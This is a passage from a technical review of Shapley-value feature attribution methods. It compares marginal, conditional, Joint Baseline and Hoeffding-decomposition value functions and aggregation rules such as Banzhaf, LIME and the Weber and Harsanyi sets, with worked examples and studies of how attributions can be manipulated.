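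In the second task, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, a kind of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Both value functions ranked the 40 genes better than chance, but the conditional one found more of them. It gave some credit to genes that the model had left out in favour of a correlated one.

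But when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, the marginal attributions spread the credit across them too. Someone looking for important genes can therefore get part of the benefit of the conditional value function by training a different model, while keeping an explanation that describes that model directly.

### Sensitive features and redundant copies

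Critics and defenders of conditional attributions both appeal to fairness. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* warns that an auditor checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic might see a non-zero conditional attribution and wrongly conclude that it does. Kumar and colleagues describe the opposite view, that such an attribution is an advantage because a lender can exclude race from its model and still discriminate through neighbourhood, which a conditional attribution to race could expose.

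The marginal value function suits the auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the characteristic as an input, and the conditional one suits the auditor who wants to know whether the model's predictions vary with it. Neither function shows whether a correlation is unfair. Chen and colleagues also point out that there are simpler ways to find proxies, such as measuring correlations.

The second auditor must also add the excluded characteristic to the game, which changes the other attributions. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model did not use body mass index, but when they included it as a player, it received conditional credit and the other features became relatively less important.

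Kumar and colleagues make the same point with an exact copy of a feature. Suppose the data for the two-feature model also contain a copy of x2, which the model ignores. The conditional Shapley value of feature 1 falls from 3.75 to 3.5. Feature 2 and its copy receive 0.5 each, so their total is 1, up from 0.75 for feature 2 alone, even though the copy adds no information. The marginal attributions would stay at 2.75 for feature 1 and 1.75 for feature 2, with 0 for the copy.

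When two features are always equal, the marginal attributions depend on how the model happens to divide its weight between them. For example, a model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2 agree on every input that can occur. The marginal value function gives all the credit to feature 1 for the first model and to feature 2 for the second, while the conditional value function divides it equally in both cases. The marginal explanations are right to differ if the aim is to check a program's code, but if the aim is to understand the outcome, the difference only reflects how training happened to turn out.

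Strong but imperfect correlation is harder to handle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that switching to conditional values does not stabilise the ranking of two correlated features that have equal effects on the outcome and symmetric causal roles. For any model in which one feature ranks higher, there is an equally accurate model in which the other does.

The gap between two features' attributions may still be smaller with conditional attributions than with marginal ones. Rozenfeld's formula for a linear model implies that, when both features have the same value, the conditional gap is 1 − ρ times the marginal gap. With a correlation ρ of 0.9, two equally good models could still rank the features in opposite orders, but the conditional gap would be a tenth as large. A user who looks at the numbers as well as the ranking would see that the two features have nearly equal conditional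 attributions.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Critics usually object that marginal replacement evaluates a model on inputs it will never receive. In Rozenfeld's example, a model uses a person's age and whether they have a driving licence, and marginal replacement would combine an age below 16 with a licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which one feature is always the product of two others. If the analyst fixes the two factors and draws the product at random, almost every input breaks this rule.

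Training puts little constraint on the model's output for such inputs, so two models can make the same predictions for all real people and still get different marginal attributions. Kumar and colleagues describe earlier work that exploited this to build discriminatory models whose explanations made them look fair. The models discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates.

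The conditional value function offers some protection, but Yeh and colleagues found that it can be manipulated too. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and deliberately made it depend on sex. They then retrained it to behave differently on unusual inputs while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of test cases. The importance assigned to sex fell sharply under the baseline and marginal value functions, and by more than half under two conditional versions.

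One of those versions used a second network to estimate the conditional averages, and the researchers altered that network for the test. This shows that a dishonest analyst could tamper with the explanation tool, but it is weaker evidence that a dishonest developer could fool an honest analyst.

Rozenfeld regards unrealistic inputs as a practical problem that better data or better-behaved models could reduce, and misplaced credit as an error of principle. This is too generous to the marginal value function when some combinations of feature values are impossible. No one can collect data about fifteen-year-olds with driving licences, so the model's output for them will remain arbitrary. But a developer testing how a program handles faulty entries may want to know that output.

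### When no two records match

One way to calculate a conditional average is to find all records that share the present features' values and average the model's output over them. This works for a few yes-or-no features but fails for continuous measurements such as blood pressure or income, because two people almost never have exactly the same value.

Suppose that each feature value of the input appears only once in the data. For any coalition except the empty one, the only matching record is then the input itself, so the coalition's value is f(x). In every joining order, the first feature raises the value from the average prediction to f(x), and all later features add nothing. Each feature comes first equally often. With d features, each therefore gets the same attribution:

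φ_i = ( f(x) − average prediction ) / d

In the two-feature model, the game's values become 0.5, 5, 5 and 5, and both features get 2.25, whereas the correct conditional attributions are 3.75 and 0.75. The equal scores contain no information about the model beyond its prediction, and they would be the same for a model that used only one of the features.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* uses the diabetes data, which cover 442 patients, to show how fragile the calculation is. Some features, such as sex, have few distinct values, so their attributions differ from those of body mass index. Adding a tiny amount of noise would leave no matching values, and all ten features would get identical scores.

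One remedy is to count records as matching when their values are close. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* reports different attributions for tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, with no clear way to choose between them. A wide tolerance also includes people who are not very similar to the person in question. Another remedy is to assume a shape for the distribution. Chen and colleagues, for example, treat the features as jointly normal.

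A third approach trains a surrogate model to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that this alone does not remove the problem. If a surrogate fits its training data perfectly, its prediction for each coalition equals the average output over exactly matching records. For example, if only one training record has x1 = 2, the surrogate returns that record's output when given only x1 = 2. The surrogate avoids equal scores only if something, such as a penalty on complexity, stops it from memorising the records.

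In practice, the conditional value function therefore also depends on how the analyst smooths the data, so two analysts who agree to use it can still produce different games.

### Replacing a missing word

Choosing a replacement is harder for text, because words have no average and no natural zero. An analyst can delete a word, but this shifts the position of every word after it and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Another option is a neutral paraphrase of the whole sentence, which Sarpong and Commey list as a possible reference.

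Some language models have a special mask symbol that stands for a hidden word. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in these hidden words during its first stage of training, so it comes closer than most models to having a real state of absence. Covert and colleagues make the same distinction for models in general, noting that a model trained on data where zeros mark missing values can treat those zeros differently from ordinary ones. But a version of BERT later adapted to classify film reviews may never have seen a mask while being trained for that task. Models that write text one word at a time, including most of those behind chatbots, usually have no mask symbol.

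*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) studies methods that represent a word's absence by replacing it with another word. In one example, a BERT classifier labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. In the ranking that Lu treats as correct, "confusing" contributes most to this label and "plot" comes second. Both random replacements and replacements that fit the context often give "plot" the wrong rank.

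A single coalition shows the cause. Suppose that "is fun but" is present and the other two words are absent. One set of replacements that fits the context gives "practice is fun but brief", and the classifier gives this sentence a probability of about 0.51 of being negative. When "plot" joins, the sentence becomes "plot is fun but brief", and the probability falls to about 0.03. "Plot" therefore gets −0.48, as if it made the review much more positive, but the change is due at least as much to removing "practice" as to adding "plot".

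Lu concludes that a good replacement should tell the model nothing about the answer. Formally, the probability of the label given the replacement word should equal its probability without any word:

p(y | replacement) = p(y)

Since p(y) is hard to estimate, Lu's method gives more weight to replacements that leave the classifier uncertain between the labels. Lu reports that this improved the explanations on several language tasks.

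The proposal selects replacement words that leave the classifier undecided, rather than words that could plausibly appear in the same position. This suits an analyst who wants to measure a word against a neutral alternative. But the resulting value function no longer describes what a reader would expect from the remaining words, and its reference point changes from one classifier to the next. The standard of correctness also depends partly on human judgment, because Lu chose the correct ranking by testing candidates that language researchers had proposed.

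Lu also acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a word can be neutral alone and still affect the prediction in combination with others. "Very" is little evidence of whether a review is positive, but it changes the force of the next adjective.

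## Can theory single out the right value function?

So far, the choice between value functions has depended on what the user wants to know. Several researchers have instead tried to settle it by proof, stating the conditions a value function should satisfy and showing that only one function satisfies them.

### Forecasts from partial information

A classifier estimates the probability of each outcome given all the features, and a regression model estimates the expected outcome. Covert and colleagues propose reading a coalition's value in the same way, as an estimate of the outcome given only the features that are present.

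The rules of probability tie these estimates together. If someone knows x1 but not x2, their expected outcome must equal the average of the expected outcomes for every possible x2, weighted by how likely each x2 is given x1:

E[Y given x1] = Σ P(x2 given x1) · E[Y given x1 and x2]

where the sum runs over the possible values of x2. If the model supplies the last term, the right-hand side is the conditional value function. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of the features, no other way of extending the model to partial inputs obeys the rules.

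The marginal game of the two-feature model violates them. It gives the empty coalition the value 0.5, but it gives feature 1 alone the value x1, which averages 0 over the data. If a forecaster expects 0.5 before learning x1, the forecasts made after learning it must also average 0.5. The conditional game meets this requirement because it gives feature 1 alone the value 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x1², which averages 0.5.

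The proof does not determine which distribution to use. The product of marginals also satisfies the rules, for a population in which the features are independent, and so does a fixed baseline, for a population in which every feature always has its reference value. Covert and colleagues call the true data distribution the natural choice, but this does not follow from the proof. The theorem does rule out some methods, such as the version of TreeSHAP that relies on information stored in the trees, because they are not consistent with any distribution.

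Conditional averaging also connects explanations to information theory, if the model is optimal, meaning that it outputs the true probabilities or the true expected outcome. A coalition's value is then the true probability of the outcome given the present features. If the explained quantity is the logarithmic loss on one example, the value becomes

v(S) = log p(y given x_S) = log [ p(y given x_S) / p(y) ] + log p(y)

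The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much less surprising the outcome y is to someone who knows the present features. Suppose 10% of all borrowers default, but 40% of those with a certain income do. For a borrower with this income who defaulted, the income provides log2(4) = 2 bits of information. The average of this quantity over the dataset is the mutual information between the features and the outcome, which SAGE divides among the features.

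Covert and colleagues admit that assuming an optimal model is optimistic. The assumption fails in many of the cases where people most want an explanation, because they suspect that the model is wrong. Suppose the true expected outcome is x1 + x2 + x1·x2, but the model outputs only x1. Given x2 = 1, the conditional value is 0.5, which is the output to expect from this model. It doesn't describe the outcome, whose true expected value is 2, or the model's computation, which doesn't use x2. The information-theoretic results do hold for any classifier when the loss compares the partial prediction with the model's full output instead of the true label, but they then measure information about the model's output.

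Covert and colleagues also draw on psychology to support conditional averaging. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who imagine how a bad event could have been avoided tend to replace something surprising with something more likely. Conditional averaging likewise gives more weight to likely alternatives. This similarity may make the explanations feel natural, but it is weak evidence that they are correct.

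The authors concede that conditional averaging can credit a feature the model does not use, and that other removal methods may suit users who want to know how the model calculates its predictions. This limits what the proof can establish. An engineer who sets x1 to 2 and lets x2 vary is not forecasting anything, so the marginal value of 2 does not violate any rule that applies to the engineer's question.

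### Axioms for the value function itself

Yeh and colleagues wanted a value function that takes account of both the model and the data and is hard to manipulate. Shapley's axioms constrain the aggregation rule, but theirs constrain the value function. They assume a model f, a data density p, an input x and a reference input r:

- **Linearity:** the value for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their values, and likewise for mixtures of densities.
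- **Symmetry:** if the model, the density and both inputs treat two features alike, adding either one to a coalition gives the same value.
- **Dummy:** a feature that affects neither the model nor the density never changes a coalition's value.
- **Null:** the value of the empty coalition depends only on the model's output and the density at r.
- **Efficiency:** the total to be shared is f(x)·p(x) − f(r)·p(r).
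- **Set relevance:** a coalition's value depends only on inputs in which its members have their actual values.
- **Robustness:** if a change to the model, multiplied by the density, is small for every input, the change in every coalition's value is small too.

Their theorem is that only one value function satisfies all seven, the Joint Baseline:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_A) · p(x_S, r_A)

This is the baseline value function multiplied by the probability density of the filled-in input. If f is an optimal classifier, the product is the joint density of the outcome and that input.

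The proof replaces f and p with versions that ignore the features in S and always use their actual values. By set relevance, this does not change the value of S. The features in S now affect neither function, so by the dummy axiom S has the same value as the empty coalition. By the null axiom, that value depends only on the new functions at r, which equal f(x_S, r_A) and p(x_S, r_A). The value must then be, by linearity, a constant times the product of these two numbers, and efficiency implies that the constant is 1.

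Yeh and colleagues remark that efficiency is needed only to fix this constant, but that depends on how one reads linearity. Their proof multiplies the density by any number, while their appendix allows only mixtures whose weights add up to one, since a density must have a total of one. With mixtures alone, the argument permits any combination of f and f·p, including the ordinary baseline value function. Efficiency still eliminates the extra term, so the theorem holds, but it now depends on efficiency for more than the constant, and that axiom already contains f·p. An analyst who wants to explain the prediction f(x) would not accept it.

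The two-feature model shows how much the density matters. The table uses (0, 0) as the reference and scales the density to a peak of 1.

| Coalition | Input | Model output | Density | Joint Baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no features | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| feature 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.069 | 0.139 |
| feature 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| both features | (2, 1) | 5 | 0.135 | 0.677 |

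The Shapley values are 0.15 for feature 1 and 0.53 for feature 2. Feature 1 ranked first under every value function in the previous section, but it ranks second here because x1 = 2 is an unusual value.

Adding a constant to the model also changes the attributions. When every prediction rises by 1, feature 1's attribution falls from 0.15 to −0.50 and feature 2's falls from 0.53 to 0.32. The other value functions for explaining a prediction would leave the attributions unchanged. A density depends on the scale of measurement, so replacing income with its logarithm can change the explanation even if every applicant still gets the same prediction.

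### What the Joint Baseline gains and costs

Robustness is the main argument for the Joint Baseline. Yeh and colleagues prove that the baseline and conditional value functions are not robust by changing a model only at an extremely rare value of x2. If the person being explained has that value, the value of the coalition containing only feature 2 changes by the full amount. The Joint Baseline multiplies the change by a tiny density, so the change almost disappears. This is useful against a developer who hides behaviour in regions without real people. But if a few real people have the rare value, the model does treat them differently, and an explanation for one of them should show it.

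In the census experiment, retraining the network hid its dependence on sex under the other value functions, but the Joint Baseline attribution to sex fell only slightly. But the test favoured the Joint Baseline, because the researchers trained the network to behave differently only where the estimated density was below a tenth of its maximum, and the Joint Baseline discounts those regions.

A simulated example used the model 10·x1 − 10·x2 and three independent normal features. At the input (3, −3, 10), the third feature has an extreme value, but the model ignores that feature. Conditional estimates from small samples gave it a larger attribution than the features the model uses, because the only record with a similar x3 was the input itself. One version needed more than 10,000 records to correct this. Yeh and colleagues report that the Joint Baseline gave the feature low importance with only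 ten records, but they treated any attribution of zero or less as ideal. With the true density and a reference of zero, the Joint Baseline gives the third feature about −0.11 and the other two 0.06 each, again with the peak density scaled to 1. The unused feature has the largest attribution in absolute terms because including its value makes the input very unlikely.

Another experiment tested explanations of an image classifier trained on 50 ImageNet classes by removing the highest-ranked pixels first and measuring the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means the curve falls faster.

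| Value function | Area for f(x)·p(x) | Area for f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Conditional, from a surrogate model | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The Joint Baseline did best on the product it is designed to explain, but the ordinary baseline did better on the prediction. The Joint Baseline's maps also concentrated on smaller parts of the object, such as an alligator's head instead of the whole animal. Part of this difference may come from a shortcut the researchers took. They set the value of every coalition with fewer than 80% of the pixels to zero, because the density is very low when many pixels are missing. As a result, only about the last fifth of each joining order counts, which changes the aggregation rule as well as the value function.

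To estimate the density, Yeh and colleagues train a second classifier to tell real inputs from inputs with masked features. If the classifier gives an input probability c of being real, the density is proportional to c/(1 − c). On the ImageNet images, this classifier took 74 seconds to train, compared with 2,976 seconds for the surrogate model that estimates conditional values. Sampling from the conditional distribution would avoid the surrogate but require 10 to 100 runs of the model for each coalition.

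The Joint Baseline therefore takes relatively little computation, but every attribution depends on the second classifier. In the census experiment, the researchers limited c to between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability. The most typical input could then count at most about 9,800 times as much as the least typical one, however large the true ratio was. An analyst who chose other limits could get different attributions from the same model and data.

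### Orthogonal and oblique projections

A third approach builds the value function from a functional decomposition of the model, with one piece for each coalition. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 that such a decomposition is unique when the features are independent. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2012) extends the result to dependent features whose joint distribution satisfies certain bounds. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version.

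We can think of each function of the features as an arrow whose length is the function's typical size over the data. Two functions are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their product averages zero. For standard normal features with a correlation of 0.5, the arrows for x1 and x2 meet at 60 degrees.

The conditional average is the orthogonal projection of the model onto the functions of x1, which makes it the function of x1 closest to the model. For the model x1 + x2, it is 1.5·x1, because x2 is positively correlated with x1 and its projection adds 0.5·x1.

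An oblique projection removes the components that should be left out by projecting parallel to them. Projecting x1 + x2 parallel to x2 gives x1, with nothing added for the correlation. This is like reading coordinates on a map whose streets meet at 60 degrees by following the streets instead of measuring at right angles.

For more complicated models, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues require each coalition's piece to be orthogonal to the pieces of all smaller coalitions inside it, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. The pieces of x1 and x2 may still be correlated. A coalition's value is the sum of its own piece and the pieces of the coalitions inside it.

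They prove that the decomposition is unique under two conditions. The first is that no group of features exactly determines a feature outside it, so a dataset that lists total debt alongside all its parts would violate it. The second limits how strongly functions of different coalitions can depend on one another, and two normally distributed features meet it if their correlation is strictly between −1 and 1. They also prove that conditional averages produce this decomposition only when the features are independent.

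The resulting value function gives no credit to a feature that the model ignores, because every piece of the decomposition that contains the feature is zero. For the model f(x) = x1, feature 2 gets 0, instead of the 0.25 it gets under the conditional value function. Unlike the marginal value function, the new value function also depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that can occur.

This combination is possible only because the first condition rules out exact copies of a feature, though it still allows near copies. At a correlation of 0.99, the models f(x) = x1 and f(x) = x2 give very similar predictions, but all the credit moves from one feature to the other. Small errors in an estimated model could therefore cause large errors in the attributions.

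### A correction to the "pure" attributions

In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi and colleagues use oblique projections to argue for the importance of choosing the right value function. They first calculate the conditional Shapley value of feature 1 in the two-feature model:

x1 + x1·x2/2 + (ρ/2)·(x1 + x1² − x2 − x2² − 1)

They object that this is not faithful to the model's formula, which contains no squares. Some researchers call this a lack of purity, although Il Idrissi and colleagues note that the term has no formal definition. They then state that oblique projections give the "pure" attributions x1 + x1·x2/2 and x2 + x1·x2/2.

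These attributions are wrong when the features are correlated. They add up to f(x), but efficiency requires them to add up to f(x) − v(∅). Every piece of the decomposition except the constant averages to zero, so v(∅) must equal the average prediction, ρ. The conditional attributions in the same paper do add up to f(x) − ρ.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues work through an example with two yes-or-no features, but we can also derive the case of normally distributed features from their theorem. The terms x1 and x2 are valid pieces because each depends on one feature and averages zero. The product x1·x2 is not a valid piece because its average given x1 is ρ·x1², which varies with x1, so we have to move part of the product into the single-feature pieces.

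Suppose we subtract ρ, c·(x1² − 1) and c·(x2² − 1) from the product. The average of x2² − 1 given x1 is ρ²·(x1² − 1). For the remainder to average zero given x1, we need

ρ·(x1² − 1) − c·(x1² − 1) − c·ρ²·(x1² − 1) = 0

which gives c = ρ/(1 + ρ²). By symmetry, the remainder also averages zero given x2. The four pieces are:

- Constant: ρ
- Feature 1: x1 + c·(x1² − 1)
- Feature 2: x2 + c·(x2² − 1)
- Both features: x1·x2 − ρ − c·(x1² + x2² − 2)

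The Shapley value divides the last piece equally, so feature 1 gets

x1 + x1·x2/2 − ρ/2 + ρ·(x1² − x2²) / (2·(1 + ρ²))

With a correlation of 0.5, c is 0.4. At the input (2, 1), the coalition values are 0.5 for no features, 3.7 for feature 1, 1.5 for feature 2 and 5 for both, and the attributions are 3.35 and 1.15. The published formulas would give 3 and 2, which are the attributions for a zero baseline.

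| Value function | Constant | Piece for feature 1 | Piece for feature 2 | Joint piece | Attribution to feature 1 | Attribution to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Oblique | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.35 | 1.15 |

The correction weakens the argument for purity. The oblique attributions also contain squares, because x1·x2 tends to be large when x1² is large. Hierarchical orthogonality assigns this predictable part to the single features. The marginal attribution to feature 1, x1 + x1·x2/2 − ρ/2, is closer to the model's formula, since it differs from the published version only by a constant.

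Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues point out that choosing orthogonal pieces at each step is itself a choice, and that other choices would lead to other decompositions. One could choose the space of joint pieces so that it contains x1·x2 as a whole, and this would reproduce the published attributions. But the analyst would have to decide in advance that the formula's terms are the right pieces, and the same model can also be written as

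f(x) = (1 + x1)·(1 + x2) − 1

In this form, the prediction is a product plus a constant. Treating the product as a joint effect would give each feature 3, as would using a baseline with both features set to −1.

Oblique projections are also hard to compute. Ordinary regression can estimate a conditional average because that average is the function of the present features closest to the model's output, but it can't estimate an oblique projection as directly. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) calls computing the decomposition a difficult and open problem, with no general closed formula for dependent features. For models made of decision trees, *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates the pieces of the decomposition from the trees and a sample of data.

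### Uniqueness for a chosen purpose

The marginal value function has its own uniqueness theorem. Hiabu and colleagues also split the model into pieces, but they require that, after averaging over any group of features without regard to the values of the others, the pieces that involve any feature in the group sum to zero. Only one decomposition satisfies this, and its Shapley values are the marginal ones. In the two-feature model, the pieces are 0.5, x1 − 0.5, x2 − 0.5 and x1·x2 + 0.5.

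The condition is useful for removing a protected characteristic from a model. If feature 1 is the protected characteristic, a developer can delete both pieces that contain it, which leaves x2, the original model averaged over feature 1. If the protected characteristic influences the other features but they don't influence it, this also removes its indirect effect on the predictions. That is a good reason to accept the condition when editing a model in this way, but not when forecasting an outcome from partial information.

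These theorems are consistent with one another because each starts from a different requirement, but the requirements can conflict. For the model f(x) = x1 with correlated features, a value function meant to track forecasts must give feature 2 some value, while one meant to show which inputs the model uses must give it none. No value function can do both, so the analyst has to decide what the explanation is for before the theorems can determine which one to use.

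## How can the values of all coalitions become one number per feature?

An aggregation rule reduces 2^d coalition values to d attributions, which loses information. For example, the marginal game of the two-feature model has the values 0.5, 2, 1 and 5 for no features, feature 1, feature 2 and both. A game with the values 0.5, 3.25, 2.25 and 5 has the same Shapley values, 2.75 and 1.75, even though it contains no interaction.

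### Rules as matrices

Most rules in use are linear, which means that they are weighted sums with fixed weights, like the rules that Gevaert and Saeys allow. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write such a rule as

φ = A·v

where v is the list of 2^d coalition values, φ is the list of d attributions, and A is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per coalition. For two features, the matrix of the Shapley value is:

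| | No features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row for feature 1 | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| Row for feature 2 | −½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |

Applying the first row to the marginal game gives −0.25 + 1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 2.75. The value function determines v, and the aggregation rule determines A.

The next table gives the weights of five linear rules. Lin and colleagues list all of them except include-one.

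| Rule | Weight of a coalition S that contains i | Weight of a coalition S that does not contain i |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if S contains all features, otherwise 0 | −1 if S contains all the other features, otherwise 0 |
| Include-one | 1 if S contains only i, otherwise 0 | −1 if S is empty, otherwise 0 |
| Mean when included | 1/2^(d−1) | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2^(d−1) | −1/2^(d−1) |
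| Shapley value | (\|S\| − 1)!·(d − \|S\|)!/d! | −\|S\|!·(d − \|S\| − 1)!/d! |

Leave-one-out scores feature i as v(all) − v(all but i), the value lost if only that feature is removed. It suits someone who wants to know whether they can do without a feature they have. But if two features carry the same information, both score zero because each can replace the other, however important they are together.

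Include-one is v(i) − v(∅), the value that a feature adds on its own. It gives redundant features full credit, but it misses features that add value only in combination with others. Both rules need d + 1 coalition values, while the other three use at least half of the 2^d values.

The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the Banzhaf value in the 1960s to measure power in weighted voting. It is the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions to all coalitions of the other features:

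β_i = (1/2^(d−1)) · Σ_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The Banzhaf value is a feature's expected marginal contribution if a separate coin flip decides whether each other feature is present. The Shapley value also averages marginal contributions, but it gives every coalition size the same total weight. With eleven features, each feature can join 1,024 coalitions of the other ten. About two thirds of these coalitions have four, five or six members, so the Banzhaf value depends mainly on contributions to coalitions of about half the features. The contribution to the empty coalition has a weight of 1/1,024 in the Banzhaf value and 1/11 in the Shapley value.

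Shapley's example of a landlord and two peasants shows the difference between Banzhaf and Shapley values. The landlord adds 0, 6, 6 and 9 to the four coalitions of peasants, which gives a Banzhaf value of 5.25. Each peasant adds 0, 6, 0 and 3 and gets 2.25. The three Banzhaf values add up to 9.75, but the crop is worth 9. The Shapley values of 5, 2 and 2 add up to exactly 9.

The mean-when-included rule, which underlies RISE, averages the values of all coalitions that contain the feature. It subtracts nothing, so adding 10 to every prediction adds 10 to every score. The average over all coalitions is halfway between the average with the feature and the average without it, so each score equals the overall average plus half the feature's Banzhaf value. The rule therefore always ranks features in the same order as their Banzhaf values, and a heat map that shows only relative importance would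 look the same under both rules.

### The same rules on two games

The conditional game of the two-feature model has the values 0.5, 5, 2 and 5. In both the marginal and the conditional game, the amount to share is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

| Rule | Marginal: feature 1 | Marginal: feature 2 | Marginal: total | Conditional: feature 1 | Conditional: feature 2 | Conditional: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
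| Order 1, then 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Order 2, then 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Shapley value | 2.75 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Banzhaf value | 2.75 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Include-one | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Mean when included | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

The two single orders and the Shapley value satisfy efficiency in every game. The Banzhaf value satisfies it here only because there are two features. Each feature can then join only the empty coalition or the one containing the other feature, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values both give each contribution a weight of one half.

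The leave-one-out and include-one scores each add up to a sum that differs from the total of 4.5 by the Harsanyi dividend of the pair, which is 2.5 in the marginal game and −1.5 in the conditional game. Leave-one-out counts the dividend twice, once for each feature, so its scores add up to 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 in the marginal game and 4.5 − 1.5 = 3 in the conditional game. Include-one omits it, so its scores add up to 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 and 4.5 + 1.5 = 6. An analyst can therefore compare the two sums to see whether synergy or redundancy dominates.

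### LIME as a fit to the game

LIME does not start from marginal contributions. It looks for a game without interactions that resembles the actual one. It chooses an intercept b0 and one coefficient b_i per feature to minimise

Σ_S w(S) · ( v(S) − b0 − Σ_{i in S} b_i )²

where w(S) says how much an error on coalition S matters. The coefficients are the attributions.

With equal weights on the four coalitions of the marginal game, the best fit has an intercept of −0.125 and coefficients of 2.75 and 1.75. It is off by 0.625, a quarter of the dividend, for every coalition because no additive game can reproduce the interaction. The coefficients are the Banzhaf values, as they are for any number of features when the weights are equal.

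Other weights turn LIME into other rules. If only the full coalition and those missing one feature count, the coefficients are the leave-one-out scores. If only the empty coalition and the single features count, they are the include-one scores. KernelSHAP uses the weights

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of the same size as S. These weights are infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the fit to match both values exactly and so makes the attributions efficient. The result is the Shapley value.

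LIME usually gives more weight to coalitions closer to the full input. Suppose the weight halves with each missing feature, so it is 1 for the coalition of both features, ½ for each single feature and ¼ for the empty coalition. The coefficients in the marginal game are then about 3.17 and 2.17, between the Shapley and the leave-one-out scores. Lin and colleagues find that LIME's default settings for tables, images and text are close to limiting cases in which LIME reduces to other methods. A user who adjusts how quickly the weights fall is therefore choosing an aggregation rule, although the software presents this as a technical setting.

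### The Weber set: averaging over joining orders

The game theorist Robert Weber studied all the rules that average marginal contributions over joining orders. Let p(π) be the probability of the order π. A rule in the Weber set gives feature i

φ_i = Σ_π p(π) · [ v(features up to and including i in π) − v(features before i in π) ]

Every such rule is efficient for the same reason as the Shapley value. In the order 2, 3, 1, for example, the intermediate values cancel:

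[v(2) − v(∅)] + [v(2,3) − v(2)] + [v(1,2,3) − v(2,3)] = v(1,2,3) − v(∅)

Since the same happens in every order and the probabilities add up to one, the average total is also v(all) − v(∅).

With two features, the probability p that feature 1 joins first determines the rule. In the marginal game, feature 1 gets 4 − 2.5p and feature 2 gets 0.5 + 2.5p, so feature 2 ranks first when p is above 0.7. In the conditional game, feature 1 gets 3 + 1.5p and feature 2 gets 1.5 − 1.5p, so feature 1 ranks first for every p.

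The Shapley value corresponds to the uniform distribution, which gives each of the d! orders probability 1/d!. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that this distribution has the highest entropy, so it suits an analyst who has no reason, such as causal knowledge, to prefer any order.

They also state that only the uniform distribution produces the Shapley value. This is true for up to three features but not for four or more. Suppose we slightly raise the probabilities of the orders 1-2-3-4 and 2-1-4-3 and lower those of 1-2-4-3 and 2-1-3-4 by the same amount. Feature 3 joins {1, 2} in one order of each pair and {1, 2, 4} in the other, so its expected contribution does not change. The same holds for the other three features. The probabilities that each feature joins each coalition define a rule, and several distributions over orders can give the same probabilities.

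An analyst can also justify using the Weber set without referring to feature orders. They may want a linear, efficient rule that never gives a feature more than its largest marginal contribution or less than its smallest. Lin and colleagues explain that the rules with these properties are exactly those in the Weber set.

### The Harsanyi set: sharing out dividends

John Harsanyi, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, introduced dividends in 1959. The dividend of a pair is one case of a definition that covers coalitions of any size. Writing Δ(S) for the dividend of S, we start with Δ(∅) = v(∅) and work upwards:

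- Δ(i) = v(i) − v(∅)

- Δ(S) = v(S) − the sum of Δ(T) over all smaller coalitions T inside S

Solving the last line gives the direct formula

Δ(S) = Σ_{T in S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of S, including S itself.

In the landlord's game, nobody produces anything alone, so the individual dividends are 0. The landlord and either peasant have a dividend of 6, and the two peasants together have a dividend of 0. The dividend of all three is 9 − 6 − 6 = −3, which is negative because the second peasant adds less than the first.

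A rule in the Harsanyi set gives each member i of a coalition S a share λ_i(S) of its dividend. The shares must not be negative, and the shares of the members of S must add up to one. Feature i then gets

φ_i = Σ_{S containing i} λ_i(S) · Δ(S)

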